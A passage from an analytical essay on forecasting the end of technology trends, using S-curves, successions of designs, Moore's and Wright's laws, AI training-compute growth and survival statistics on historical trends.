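Experts have also set limits on human life expectancy that proved too low. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), by the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, tracks the highest female life expectancy in any country each year. It rose in nearly a straight line, by about three months per year, from 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a limit of 64.75 years, unaware that life expectancy for women in New Zealand was already higher. On average, life expectancy in some country exceeded a published limit within five years.

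More recent evidence suggests a slowdown. The straight line would have reached about 90 by 2024, but life expectancy for Japanese women was about 87. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas forecast that average lifespan in 23 rich countries would rise 37% to 52% less per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000 than for people born earlier in the century. The result is a forecast because most of these people are still alive, and it measures something slightly different from Oeppen and Vaupel's record.

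More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five, which had fallen so close to zero that further declines could add little to life expectancy. Demographers could have foreseen that limit without fitting a curve to life expectancy. They couldn't similarly foresee how far medicine could reduce deaths at 80, and the published ceilings were wrong about that.

### Limits known in advance

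The single S-curve works much better when the ceiling comes from outside the data, as with Fisher and Pry's market shares. Disease outbreaks can also have an outside limit, which needn't be the number of people who can still catch the disease. In the Zika epidemic in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, estimates of the final number of cases settled down only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce from May, so *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* argued that the turning point would probably come before then. It found that the closer the assumed date was to the real one, the better the projected total.

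Even a rough estimate of the ceiling can be useful when growth is fast. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by ln(10)/k years, or about 3.3 doubling times. If a quantity doubles every year and we know its ceiling to within a factor of ten, we can date the inflection point to within about 3.3 years. If it doubles every 20 years, the same uncertainty about the ceiling gives a range of about 66 years.

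Growth can stop well before it reaches an upper bound. Spain's population of 47 million limited how many people there could catch COVID-19, but the lockdown stopped the first wave long before it came near that limit. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* shows that chance can also make the final size of an outbreak highly uncertain, even if we know exactly how fast the disease spreads and how fast patients recover.

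Physical bounds are the most dependable, provided the forecaster knows what they apply to. Physicists calculate that a solar cell with a single layer of silicon can turn at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity. The best laboratory cells of this kind already exceed 27%, so their efficiency can't rise much further, however fast it rose in the past. But cells with an added layer of perovskite, which captures light that silicon uses poorly, have reached about 34%.

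## The technology as a succession of designs

Adding a perovskite layer to a silicon cell creates a new design with a higher efficiency limit, so solar cells can keep improving after plain silicon cells have stopped. Each design levels off, but the overall trend can continue as long as better designs keep replacing old ones.

### Envelopes, guideposts and cascades

In the 1960s the American physicist Robert Ayres promoted envelope-curve forecasting. The forecaster plots the S-curve of each successive design on one chart, draws a smooth line that touches them all, and extends the line. The forecaster is thus predicting that another design will arrive without knowing what it will be. Ayres (2006), in *Turning Point*, defends such extrapolation on the grounds that the economy has a lot of inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than not. Inertia is a reason to expect next year to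 resemble this one, but it doesn't explain where the next design will come from.

*The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) goes further, describing progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. Research is productive just after a breakthrough, then yields less as engineers use up the best ideas and approach the next barrier. In one of Ayres's examples, turning pig iron into steel in bulk takes a temperature of about 1,540°C. Raising furnace temperatures from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was therefore of little use, but going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C, as Henry Bessemer did in the 1850s, eventually led to skyscrapers, barbed wire and mass-produced cars. Ayres thinks experts can often see such an opportunity coming, but that its timing is much harder to predict, partly because it depends on progress in other fields.

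Devendra Sahal, in a 1981 book on innovation, introduced the idea of a technological guidepost, a basic design whose essential features stay the same while engineers add many small improvements. As AI Impacts summarizes it, progress stops when engineers have built the best possible version of the design and restarts with a new guidepost. The plateaus in AI Impacts' collection could therefore be gaps between designs. But a plateau alone doesn't show that a design has reached its limit, because AI Impacts also lists other possible causes, such as regulation, or cheap fuel, which gives farmers less reason to want efficient tractors.

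Ray Kurzweil, who makes the boldest claim of the three, traces computing through five technologies since about 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argues that as each one neared its limits, the pressure to find another increased. Computations per dollar kept growing after clock speeds stalled, so the stall doesn't count against his argument. The genomics article *The real cost of sequencing* takes a similar view of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It attributes decades of roughly exponential growth to many overlapping S-curves.

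### Multiplying S-curves

How can curves that all level off add up to a steady trend? A theorem in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, covers the case in which a technology has several components and its performance is their product. If there are k components, with inflection points α units of time apart, then

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

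Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The theorem requires α to be at least 2, so that the inflection points are reasonably far apart.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Each component grows at a rate close to 1 while it is far below its ceiling, at half that rate at its inflection point, and hardly at all later on. The growth rate of the whole is therefore roughly the number of components that haven't yet reached their inflection points. Before the first inflection point, f grows like e^(kx). Between the first and the last, it is approximately

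f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²),

which has a growth rate of k − x/α. That rate falls steadily and reaches zero at x = kα, the last inflection point. From then on, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

Suppose there are three components, each of which doubles every two years at first, with inflection points in years 10, 20 and 30.

| Years | Components still growing fast | Growth over the decade | Doubling time in mid-decade |
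| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | 3 | 16,000-fold | 8 months |
| 10 to 20 | 2 | 990-fold | 12 months |
| 20 to 30 | 1 | 33-fold | 2 years |
| 30 to 40 | 0 | 2-fold | 13 years |

Performance grows enormously for 30 years, but on a logarithmic chart the line bends throughout. Someone with noisy data from a single decade could easily mistake the growth for an exponential. Maintaining the 12-month doubling time of the second decade would require a new component every ten years, each starting its fast growth as an old one levels off. With a fixed set of components, the trend has to slow down. The forecast therefore depends on whether anyone will add components, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

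They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the assumption that components multiply. It is plausible for parts that work together, such as a language model and the reasoning methods that developers train into it, but it doesn't suit designs that replace each other. A jet engine, for example, doesn't multiply the speed of a propeller. When each new design replaces the last, ends up m times as good, and arrives every τ years, performance grows on average by a factor of m^(1/τ) a year. The trend slows if the improvements get smaller or new designs arrive less often.

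### The airspeed record

Wilbur Wright flew at about 61 km/h in 1905. By 1939 a German Messerschmitt had reached 755 km/h with a piston engine and a propeller, so the record had grown by nearly 8% a year. But propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. In 1969 the American pilot Darryl Greenamyer raised the record for piston-engined aircraft to 777 km/h, an increase of just 3% in thirty years.

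By then jets had taken over. A British Gloster Meteor flew at 976 km/h in 1945, and a Lockheed YF-12A reached 3,331 km/h in 1965, an increase of just over 6% a year. Then the jet curve flattened too. On July 28, 1976, Eldon Joersz flew a Lockheed SR-71 "Blackbird" at 3,529.56 km/h, only 6% faster than the 1965 record. His record still stood in 2016, according to *40 Years Ago Today*, a press release from the FAI, the federation that ratifies aviation records, and it has now lasted 50 years.

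The trend had to end at some point. If the record had kept growing at its pace from 1945 to 1965, it would now be about 140,000 km/h, more than three times the speed needed to leave Earth. But this doesn't explain why the record stopped at 3,530 km/h.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the last generation of engines, ramjets, reached its limit at about that speed. But the federation's record entry, FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, lists the aircraft as a turbojet with Pratt & Whitney J-58 engines. The two are easy to confuse because at high speed the J-58 worked somewhat like a ramjet, sending some air around its core and straight to the afterburner. The difference matters for the forecast because ramjets can exceed 3,500 km/h, as unmanned test vehicles had already shown in the 1950s.

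Physics did limit the SR-71's speed. Air heats up as it slows down inside the engine intake, and the compressor could tolerate only a little over 400°C. But a different design, the X-15 rocket plane, had already flown much faster, reaching about 7,270 km/h in 1967. Its flights didn't count toward the record because a bomber carried it into the air.

There was little demand for faster aircraft. Ayres notes that the power an aircraft needs rises steeply near the speed of sound. The supersonic airliner Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as slower aircraft, and it lost money despite high fares and large subsidies. Military demand was also small. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, and satellites could do much of the same reconnaissance without risking a pilot. The US Air Force retired its last SR-71s in 1998.

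Demand therefore seems to best explain why the trend ended, although physics determined how much extra speed would cost. An engineer in 1967 who asked only whether a faster design was possible would have pointed to the X-15 and expected the record to keep rising.

### Chip density

New transistor designs kept replacing older ones. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, measured the number of transistors per square millimeter on each year's densest Fairchild or Intel chip from 1959 to 2013. They chose density because chips also got bigger, so the number of transistors per chip overstates how fast transistors shrank.

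Burg and Ausubel found six pulses of growth. In a typical pulse, density rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They link the pulses to specific advances, including the first commercial planar transistor in 1959, silicon gates around 1971 and, in the 1990s, a method of printing circuits with deep-ultraviolet lasers. The formula for replacements fits these figures well. A tenfold improvement every nine years is growth of 29% a year (10^(1/9) ≈ 1.29), or a doubling about every 33 months. Burg and Ausubel get the same doubling time when they fit a plain exponential to the years after 1973. If each new advance had taken 12 years instead of nine, growth would have been 21% a year.

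The case for exactly six pulses is weaker. An exponential with one change of rate scores −26 on a version of the AIC adjusted for small samples, where lower is better. A curve with two long waves scores −40, and the six pulses score −46. Both wave models are clearly better than the exponential, but six waves are only modestly better than two. The procedure that located the pulses looked for spurts followed by at least four nearly flat years, so some of the regularity may come from the method. Some may also arise because chip companies need time to earn back their research costs before launching a replacement.

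Burg and Ausubel then treat the six pulses as points on one larger S-curve and project one or two more pulses before density levels off for good. They call this a speculative leap, and six points are very few for estimating a ceiling. At least one more pulse followed, but at another company. Intel's densest chips had roughly 10 million transistors per square millimeter in 2013. Apple's M1 processor, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced in 2020, had about 130 million. Intel struggled for years to introduce its own next generation, so a forecaster who followed only Intel would have seen a long plateau while density kept rising elsewhere in the industry.

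### Nails

Brian Potter, who writes about construction and manufacturing, argues in *The Origins of Efficiency* (2025) that gains from a new production process follow an S-curve and that these curves stack up over time. He also warns that a successor isn't always available, according to *The Long March of Process*, a review of the book in American Affairs. The book's examples include early nail production, as The Dangerous Economist's *Efficiency and Creative Destruction* (2025) notes, and the price of nails shows what can happen when no successor appears.

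Nails are useful for this purpose because the product has changed little. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, describes three overlapping eras of nail making. Blacksmiths hammered nails out by hand, at about one a minute. From the late eighteenth century, machines cut them from strips of iron. In the 1880s manufacturers began switching to steel wire. A worker tending seven modern machines can now make about 3,500 nails a minute.

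Between the late 1700s and the middle of the twentieth century, the price of a nail fell by a factor of about ten relative to other consumer prices. Most of the fall came in two periods: from the early 1820s to 1860, as factories mechanized nail cutting, and from the early 1880s to about 1930, after wire nails arrived. Prices were fairly flat for the two decades in between. Since the 1930s they have risen, and no fourth kind of nail has replaced the wire nail, which looks much as it did in the 1890s.

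This fits the idea that the succession of designs stopped, but the rise in price is partly an artifact. Sichel notes that imports took up to 70% of the American market by the 1980s and that domestic manufacturers moved into specialty nails, which cost more, so his later prices probably aren't for the same basic nail. Import prices for a broader group of metal goods fell by nearly 60% between 1974 and 2018, after adjusting for inflation. More expensive steel also pushed nail prices up, which has little to do with the design of nails or the machines that make them.

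The nail gun, which became widely available in the early 1980s, was another kind of successor. Sichel roughly calculates that the full cost of driving one nail in 2020, including wages, was 7.7 cents with a hammer and 3.6 cents with a nail gun. Someone tracking only the price of nails would conclude that progress ended around 1930 and miss the large drop in the cost of fastening two boards together half a century later.

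### How long do the flat stretches last?

One objection to this approach is that a new design may not arrive when the current one levels off. Progress would then be interrupted by plateaus, and the theory gives no way to predict their length. The plateaus in the AI Impacts collection lasted from five to 53 years. A forecaster who is confident that something will eventually replace the current design may therefore still be wrong about the next 20 years.

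The objection is correct, and a simple model shows how much depends on it. Suppose the current design has r years of growth left, and successors arrive at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that the trend will then stay flat for more than L years is

e^(−(r + L)/τ).

If the current design has three years of growth left, the chance of a flat stretch longer than five years is 14% when successors arrive every four years on average, 37% when they arrive every eight, and 61% when they arrive every 16. Past arrivals give only a rough estimate of τ because most technologies have had few of them. Nails, for example, have had two new designs in more than three centuries.

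Arrivals may also be more regular than the model assumes. The midpoints of the six chip pulses were six to 11 years apart, whereas random arrivals with the same average would usually vary far more. Chipmakers planned for steady progress and spent heavily to achieve it, which probably made arrivals more regular, but nobody made a similar effort for airspeed after 1976.

People who trust the overall curve reply that forecasters tend to exaggerate obstacles, because they can see what drives a trend today and what might stop it, but can't list designs that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose five lines of research each have an independent 30% chance of producing a successor within five years. A forecaster who knows about only two of them would put the chance of a successor at 1 − 0.7², or 51%, when it is actually 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

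In 1987 Ayres listed problems that had proved much harder than experts expected, including computer chess, machine translation and nuclear fusion. He wrote that progress in chess had slowed and that nobody was still predicting when computers would catch up with the best players. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Funding for AI research was in a slump for most of that decade, but chess programs kept improving. Machine translation is now routine, but there is still no commercial fusion power.

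But lists of obstacles are incomplete too. After the hydrogen bomb, most scientists assumed that fusion reactors would be about as easy to build as fission reactors. Later research revealed the instabilities that make hot plasma so hard to contain. Whether forecasters overlook more solutions or more obstacles is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by field. In energy, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels. That only partly supports the reply, because the technologies that matter most today are likely to be the ones that did better than expected.

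The reply therefore justifies a somewhat shorter τ than one based on a list of known candidates, but it doesn't justify assuming that τ is zero. Working prototypes are better evidence than the reply or the list, since they show that at least one successor is possible. But someone must still want a successor enough to pay for it. The X-15 flew twice as fast as the SR-71 nine years before Joersz set his record, yet nobody has built an aircraft that can take off from a runway and break that record.

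## Trends that people work to keep going

Trends also differ in whether anyone is trying to sustain them. Chipmakers kept paying for smaller transistors for half a century, but nobody paid for an aircraft to beat the SR-71. In an engineered trend, people coordinate to keep a quantity growing at a target rate. An emergent trend results from many separate decisions by people who have no such target. The long fall in nail prices was emergent, because each manufacturer only wanted to undercut its rivals.

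An engineered trend ends when the people behind it run out of money or lose the will to continue, even if better designs are still possible. An emergent trend ends when no improvements are left that are cheap enough to be worth making. Most real trends are a mixture of the two. As worthwhile improvements become scarcer, maintaining the same rate of progress costs more, so the measured trend can look steady even as spending on it rises.

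### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that this cost was lowest at 50 components per chip, and that this number had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

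Moore had five data points, starting with a single transistor in 1959. Under Gott's rule, this six-year-old trend would have had a 38% chance (6/16) of lasting another ten years. It did last. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components by 1975, so his prediction was off by only a factor of two.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then worked out where the growth had come from.

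| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Increase | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| "Cleverness" | about 100-fold | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000-fold | 16 |

Moore used "cleverness" to mean designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips wasted almost none, so he expected at most another fourfold gain from cleverness. The other two sources had together supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. He predicted that the overall rate would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

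This is an example of the previous section's point that when S-curves are multiplied together, the growth rate falls when one of them levels off. Microprocessors have roughly followed the two-year rate, although Intel abandoned the memory chip that Moore used as evidence because the chip made too many errors. If any lasting change of rate counts as an ending, the original Moore's law ended in its second decade and the famous two-year version replaced it.

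### From forecast to plan

In the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association turned the forecast into a schedule. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software at the same time, and no supplier wants to develop its part years before the others. Each supplier could see from the association's roadmap what the industry would need and when. Andrew Kahng's *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) describes the later international version, which involved well over 1,000 scientists and engineers and covered the next 15 years. Participants used "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet. Governments and companies used the roadmap to decide what research to fund.

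Moore came to call his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believed it would lose business if it fell behind the curve. Expectations could also change the rate. Moore recalled that once companies recognized that a new generation arrived every three years, they began aiming for two to get ahead of competitors. IBM similarly raised the storage density of its hard drives by about 25% a year for 35 years, a pace that protected its profits, and then ordered a rate of 60% when smaller rivals began to improve faster.

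The writer Kevin Kelly tells these stories in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a 2009 essay on The Technium, but he thinks self-fulfillment can't be the whole explanation. Several trends were under way before anyone had noticed them or set a target. Hard-drive density had been growing exponentially since 1956, nine years before Moore's article, and Kurzweil's curve for computations per dollar goes back to about 1900. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published exponential curves for the cost of reading DNA, reviewers objected that they knew of no evidence for such a trend. Kelly also points out that solar panels and batteries didn't improve the way chips did, even though investors would have liked them to. He concludes that the materials make such progress inevitable and that money affects only its speed.

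The argument from timing is the stronger of the two. Chips also support it, since the doublings from 1959 to 1965 happened before Moore plotted them. But it explains how a trend starts and does little to explain why it continues for another 50 years. The argument about solar panels is much weaker now than when Kelly wrote. A shortage of purified silicon had kept panel prices up for several years by then, but solar modules now cost less than 1% of what they did in the mid-1970s, and lithium-ion battery packs have become about 90% cheaper since 2010.

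Moore's law therefore seems to have started as an emergent trend and become an engineered one, so its long life is weaker evidence about how long a trend will last when nobody is organizing to maintain it.

### The rising price of a steady trend

Economists have estimated how much extra effort the steady rate required. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, conclude that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their method rests on a simple identity:

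growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of about 40 makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, then divided the total by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year, the continuous rate that gives a doubling every two years. On that assumption, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

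The exact figure depends on whose research is counted. If each company's spending is counted only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, the factor is 8. For Intel alone it is 347, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971. Every version shows a large fall, so the fall itself is much more certain than its size.

What would have happened if the money had stopped growing? Suppose that research gets harder as chips get denser, at the pace these figures imply. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate after t years would be

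35% / (1 + 0.068t).

After ten years, growth would have fallen to 21% a year, doubling transistor counts every 3.3 years. After 20 years it would be 15%, doubling them every 4.7 years. A budget that levels off therefore slows growth gradually, whereas halving the number of researchers would halve the growth rate at once. A forecaster who looked only at the chart of transistor counts could not see either slowdown coming.

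### When clock speeds stopped and transistor counts didn't

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power each transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension by 30% and lower the voltage by the same percentage, each transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast on half the power. Twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip gets no hotter.

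The table shows what happens in each generation if the voltage can't fall.

| | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) identifies two limits on Dennard scaling. Engineers struggled to lower the voltage below one volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. The post dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when manufacturers redesigned that layer with new materials. *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf, 2020) dates it to 2004.

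Personal computer clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, an increase of 37% a year. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004 and at a peak of 6.2 gigahertz in 2024, an increase of 2.5% a year. Transistor counts kept doubling, and manufacturers spent the extra transistors on more cores. The same industry, with the same roadmap and rising budgets, kept the transistor trend going but could extend the clock-speed trend only as long as it had a way to get rid of the heat.

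The roadmap was slow to reflect this. Kahng reports that its 2001 edition projected that clock speeds would rise 17% a year. The 2007 edition cut this to 8%, and by 2013 the likely figure for the next edition was 4%. Over 15 years, these rates would multiply clock speed by 10.5, 3.2 and 1.8. Kahng adds in a footnote that actual speeds were already visibly flattening in 2007, but the group felt that projecting zero growth would stall innovation that other kinds of chips needed.

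That was a reasonable way to set a target, but it made the roadmap a poor forecast. Kurzweil took his clock-speed projection from the 2002 edition, so he was in effect using the industry's targets as data. The people who maintain an engineered trend usually know the most about it, but they also have a reason not to announce that it is ending.

### Chips in 2026

The shared roadmap didn't last either. According to the technology site HEXUS, the number of companies making the most advanced transistors fell from 19 in 2001 to four in 2016, and the remaining companies preferred their own plans to a common one. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reports that the roadmap's last edition predicted it would no longer be economical to make transistors smaller by 2021, although manufacturers could still fit more into the same area by stacking them. A successor roadmap,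 IRDS (2016), projected that the shrinking of chip features would level off around 2024. Shalf expected the whole trend to flatten by 2025.

Transistor density is still rising, but much more slowly than before. TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometer" chips in late 2025. It advertises a density about 15% higher than that of the process it introduced two years earlier, whereas the old trend would have required a 100% increase. According to press reports, the new wafers cost anywhere from 10% to 50% more than the old ones. The cost of a transistor has therefore either fallen slightly or risen by as much as 30%.

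Manufacturers have partly compensated by joining several pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on a single die. Its Rubin processor, announced for 2026, has 336 billion, mostly on two large dies. Transistors per processor have therefore doubled about every 1.9 years, in line with Moore's schedule, but transistors per large die have taken about 3.7 years to double.

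*It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) argues that Moore's law can't end because its definition keeps changing. That fairly describes how people use the name, but it doesn't help a forecaster. A 2016 prediction that doubling every two years would stop was right for density but wrong for transistors per processor. Adding dies also raises the cost and power use of each processor, so the trend in transistors per processor depends more on buyers' budgets than the density trend did.

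### Wright's law

Moore's law relates progress to the calendar. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright related it to experience instead. He found that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. In general, if x is cumulative production, the cost of a unit is

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b),

and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, a typical value, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

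If production grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate, and the cost falls at a steady rate per year. A chart of cost against time then looks like Moore's law. It departs from Moore's law when production growth changes. In the table, production has been growing by 30% a year for a long time, and the cost is 100 in year 0. Growth then stays at 30%, slows to 10% or stops.

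| Growth in production after year 0 | Cost in year 10 | Cost in year 20 | Fall in cost during year 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% a year | 43 | 18 | 8.1% |
| 10% a year | 59 | 41 | 3.3% |
| None | 68 | 57 | 1.3% |

Engineers learn equally well from each doubling of cumulative production in all three cases, but in the second and third they have to wait longer for the next doubling. Those two trends have therefore ended on a chart of cost against time, but they continue unchanged on a chart of cost against cumulative production.

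The cost of solar power may soon fall more slowly, even without any technical barrier. The world had installed about 3,000 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If capacity had kept growing by 28% a year, the next doubling would have taken less than three years. If additions stay near 600 gigawatts a year, it will take five years, and the one after that will take ten. At a 20% cost reduction per doubling, the annual fall in cost would slow from about 8% to 4% and then to 2%.

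Wright's law doesn't show that experience causes the savings. Lower costs also lead people to buy more, which raises production, and research may cut costs regardless of how much factories produce. If research is the main cause, a slowdown in production would slow the fall in costs less than the table suggests.

### AI training compute

Developers have to pay for growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train the largest AI systems. In May 2018 OpenAI estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Two months later Ryan Carey argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, that spending couldn't sustain this trend for more than another 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically.

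If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 1.4-fold a year, so spending on the largest training run has to grow about eightfold a year for the trend to continue. If the largest run cost $10 million in 2018, the largest would cost more than $5 billion in 2021 and nearly $400 billion in 2023.

Growth at that rate ended even sooner than Carey's limit. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of OpenAI's chart, dates from October 2017. By OpenAI's figures, its language model GPT-3 used only about twice as much computation in 2020, but it would have used more than 500 times as much if the trend had continued. GPT-3 probably cost a few million dollars to train, so developers could have afforded larger runs but had not yet decided they were worth the money.

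The choice of cases also made the trend appear to end more abruptly. The research group Epoch AI later collected data on more than 100 systems and treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier. It found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. By that measure, OpenAI reported a faster trend partly because its chart ended at an unusually large training run.

The slower trend has lasted. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Between the two models, training compute doubled every 5.8 months, or grew 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The remaining growth, about 1.7-fold a year, comes from better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training runs.

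Much of the trend depends on rising budgets. On these figures, if spending on the largest run stopped growing but everything else continued, the doubling time would rise from about six months to about 15 months. Developers also can't keep lengthening runs or reducing precision forever. If cheaper chips were the only remaining source of growth, the doubling time would be about two years.

In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion on capital projects that year, mostly data centers. That was about 60% more than in 2025 and about 2% of US economic output. Another three and a half years of 60% annual growth would take that share past 10%, which seems very unlikely unless AI also makes the economy much larger. Power demand is also rising quickly. The largest AI computing site in early 2025 needed about 300 megawatts, and Epoch AI expected five American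 sites to reach a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, during 2026.

No roadmap sets a target for training compute, so it isn't engineered quite as chip density was. But the companies behave much as Moore described, each spending heavily because it fears falling behind the others. A loss of confidence could therefore spread quickly. However, data centers take years to plan and build, so a forecaster can use orders and construction sites to predict part of the growth over the next year or two. The equivalent evidence for chip density, a list of red bricks, was much harder to interpret.

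### Scaling laws and the calendar

Developers buy so much computation because of scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the resources used in training. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell with training compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05),

provided that developers divided the computation well between the size of the model and the amount of text. Ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11%. The pattern held across several orders of magnitude.

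This regularity is emergent in the sense that nobody chose the exponent or worked to keep it constant. But the formula doesn't include time, so, like Wright's law, it becomes a trend over time only when someone keeps supplying the input. The loss falls by about 7% a year if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, but by less than 2% if that growth slows to 1.4-fold. A scaling law could therefore hold perfectly even as the trend that people care about ends.

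The scaling law itself could also fail, for example if developers ran out of useful text. A forecaster worried about this would check whether the newest models perform as well as their training compute predicts. Whether developers can keep increasing that compute is a separate question, and the evidence for it is in budgets and power supplies. Past scaling laws that held for a long time are relevant to whether this one will hold, but they are almost no help in predicting whether compute will keep growing.

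Progress wouldn't necessarily stop if compute stopped growing, because researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less of it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Nobody knows how fast these gains would continue if the supply of compute were fixed, since researchers need large experiments to discover which of their ideas work.

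## How long past technology trends lasted

The AI Impacts collection, the source of the 4% hazard rate, is the nearest thing to a register of when technology trends began and ended. Its eleven series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted from 5 to 78 years, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. The series spent almost half their time on plateaus. The longest period of progress was in the temperature at which materials superconduct, which rose from 1910 to 1988. The longest plateau was in the altitude record for crewed flight, which had stood for 53 years when the collection appeared in 2023.

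On these figures, a trend has about a 7.5% chance of ending within two years. There are so few cases that sampling error alone could put the true chance anywhere from about 4.5% to 11%.

The choice of data adds uncertainty. No rise or plateau in the collection is shorter than five years, probably because AI Impacts judged them by eye and shorter ones are hard to see on a chart. Some of the series come from a study of sudden jumps in technology, and progress has often stalled before a jump, so the collection may exaggerate how often progress stops. The recorded ages can also be too low. For example, the series on steam power plant efficiency begins in 1920, when engineers had already been improving steam engines for two centuries.

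### Counting trends that haven't ended

Several of the rises were still under way when the data ended. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Daepp and colleagues applied to companies, includes each of these censored cases until its data end. Five rises from the collection show how it works.

| Period of progress | Length in years | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiber-optic capacity, 1975–1985 | 10 | Plateau |
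| Light intensity, 1995–2010 | 15 | Data stopped |
| Tractor efficiency, 1920–1940 | 20 | Plateau |
| Bridge spans, 1900–1937 | 37 | Plateau |
| Bridge spans, 1982–2020 | 38 | Data stopped |

All five trends reach age 10, when one ends, so four fifths survive. The light-intensity trend leaves the calculation at 15 because nobody knows what happened to it after that. Of the three trends left, one ends at 20, so two thirds survive. One of the last two ends at 37. The estimated chance of lasting more than 20 years is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, and the chance of lasting more than 37 is half of that, or 27%.

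The estimated share of trends lasting more than 20 years is one in three if the two unfinished trends are left out, and two in five if they are treated as ending when the data stopped. Both estimates are too low because they don't account for those two trends continuing past the end of the data.

The method assumes that the data stop for reasons unrelated to the trend. Many of the chemical prices in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) stop in the early 1970s because they come from a book published in 1972, which doesn't bias the results. But if researchers stopped updating a chart because progress was becoming dull, the method would make trends seem to last longer than they do.

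We can apply the same method to the whole collection. The dates of the individual series give 24 rises, one more than the published count. Eighteen had ended and six were still going. Half of the trends end within 16 years. About 79% last more than 10 years, 27% more than 20 and 20% more than 40. A constant hazard rate of 3.9% a year would give 68%, 46% and 21%.

| Age of trend | Years of progress | Endings | Hazard rate per year |
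| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10 years | 219 | 5 | 2.3% |
| 10 to 20 years | 113 | 10 | 8.8% |
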